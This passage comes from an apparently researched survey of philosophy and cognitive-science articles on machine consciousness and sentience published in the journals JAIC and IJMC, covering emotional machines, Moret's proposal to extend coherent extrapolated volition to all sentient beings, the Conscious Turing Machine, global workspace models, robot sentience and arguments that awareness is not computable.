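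In March 2022 Garret Merriam argued in JAIC for nearly the opposite of Metzinger's proposal. Merriam wrote that AI researchers were teaching machines to act as if they had emotions without giving them any. He expected this to cause serious trouble as machines became part of daily life, because moral reasoning requires emotions and people will expect their feelings to be returned. Merriam therefore wanted machines with real emotions, and answered the objection that such machines would be too dangerous. Both writers think it matters whether a machine really feels, but a machine with the full range of emotions could presumably be miserable, which is the risk Metzinger wanted to rule out.

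Moret's article of September 2023 dealt with a different danger, that a future superintelligent AI might neglect all sentient beings except humans. One proposed goal for such a system is coherent extrapolated volition, under which the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Moret proposed to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings instead, including animals and any digital minds that may come to exist. Moret thought it wrong to rely on wiser humans choosing to protect these beings, though they might well do so, because the result could be suffering on an enormous scale if they didn't. The extrapolation is difficult because, while it is fairly clear what it means for a person to want something different after learning more, it is much less clear for a fish. The article is about machine learning only in the sense that the AI would have to learn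 these values, and Moret offers no algorithm for doing so.

### Workspaces, robots, qualia and limits

The older research programmes continued alongside this work. The clearest example is global workspace theory, which Baars and Franklin had brought to IJMC's first issue. In March 2021 Manuel Blum, a Turing Award winner, and Lenore Blum published a 42-page article that formalised the theory as a machine, the Conscious Turing Machine. It has a very large number of processors that work in parallel. Each one submits a small chunk of information with a weight for its importance. The chunks compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and those with more weight are more likely to win. The overall winner enters a short-term memory that holds only one chunk, and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors. Blum and Blum defined conscious awareness as the reception of this broadcast.

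That specifies precisely what the machine is conscious of at any moment. Blum and Blum also suggested that it would feel conscious because it has processors that maintain a model of the world and produce inner speech. Their argument for this relied on how well the model agreed with intuition and the scientific evidence, and a sceptic could accept every definition and still deny that the machine feels anything. The machine is a mathematical model in the tradition of Turing and has no connection to language models.

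Other authors programmed workspaces and tested them. Wenjie Huang, Chella and Angelo Cangelosi (2022) built one in which an attention mechanism controls what enters, and it reproduced two effects seen in human attention. People who watch a rapid series of images for two targets often miss the second if it comes shortly after the first, which psychologists call the attentional blink, but they tend to notice it if it comes immediately after. A mechanism for synchronising the workspace helped the model reproduce the latter effect. The results are evidence that the model is functionally similar to human attention in its timing, and Huang and colleagues stated that nobody had yet achieved machine consciousness. In the same issue, Eduardo Garrido-Merchán and colleagues reported that simulated agents benefited from a workspace when they had to find the best position in a changing environment.

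The journal also kept publishing articles on robots and bodies. Franklin co-wrote two articles in 2021, one on how an artificial agent could represent its own body. That September, Zohar Bronfman, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka asked when robots would be sentient. In their view, consciousness evolved together with an open-ended form of learning, in which an animal can keep forming new associations in every area of its life. A robot with this ability might need soft, sensitive materials, a body that develops along with its behaviour, and some ultimate value, such as its own survival, that gives meaning to what it learns, none of which a chatbot has. World Scientific had dropped the aim of building better control systems from the journal's description, but a 2023 article on consciousness and the aircraft of the future still had that aim.

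The journal returned to qualia in its December 2022 issue, with articles by William Rapaport and by Pentti Haikonen, whose book IJMC had discussed at length in 2014. It also continued to publish arguments that machines cannot be conscious, chiefly from Kak, who published four articles in 2022 and 2023. By comparison, the journal is known to have printed two articles with a language model in the title. In "The Limits to Machine Consciousness", Kak accepted that machines can replicate any cognitive task that does not depend on awareness, but argued that awareness is not computable. Kak treated consciousness as a category of its own and held that this was consistent with quantum mechanics. The view that awareness is computable may also be consistent with quantum mechanics, so this does little to support Kak's position. Kak followed this paper in 2023 with "No-Go Theorems on Machine Consciousness".

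The special issues do not suggest a turn to machine learning either. *Machine Consciousness and Humanitarian AI* (2024), with Chella as guest editor, was about Montemayor's book *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*. Montemayor introduced the discussion and replied to the commentators, a format IJMC had also used for exchanges about books. The issue revived the phrase "machine consciousness", and its papers' titles deal with dignity, human rights, decolonisation and attention. Robin Zebrowski's contribution compared Montemayor's ideas with 4E cognition. In 2021, Zebrowski and Eli McGraw had argued that AI researchers neglect social cognition, and that the interaction between a person and a machine is a system that researchers can measure and model in its own right.

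The 2025 call for papers on 4E cognition therefore continued an existing line of work in the journal. Gouveia hoped for a dialogue between philosophy, cognitive science and AI research. The deadline was the end of October 2025, so the special issue is very unlikely to have appeared before 2026, and no known contents list or announcement shows that it has been published.
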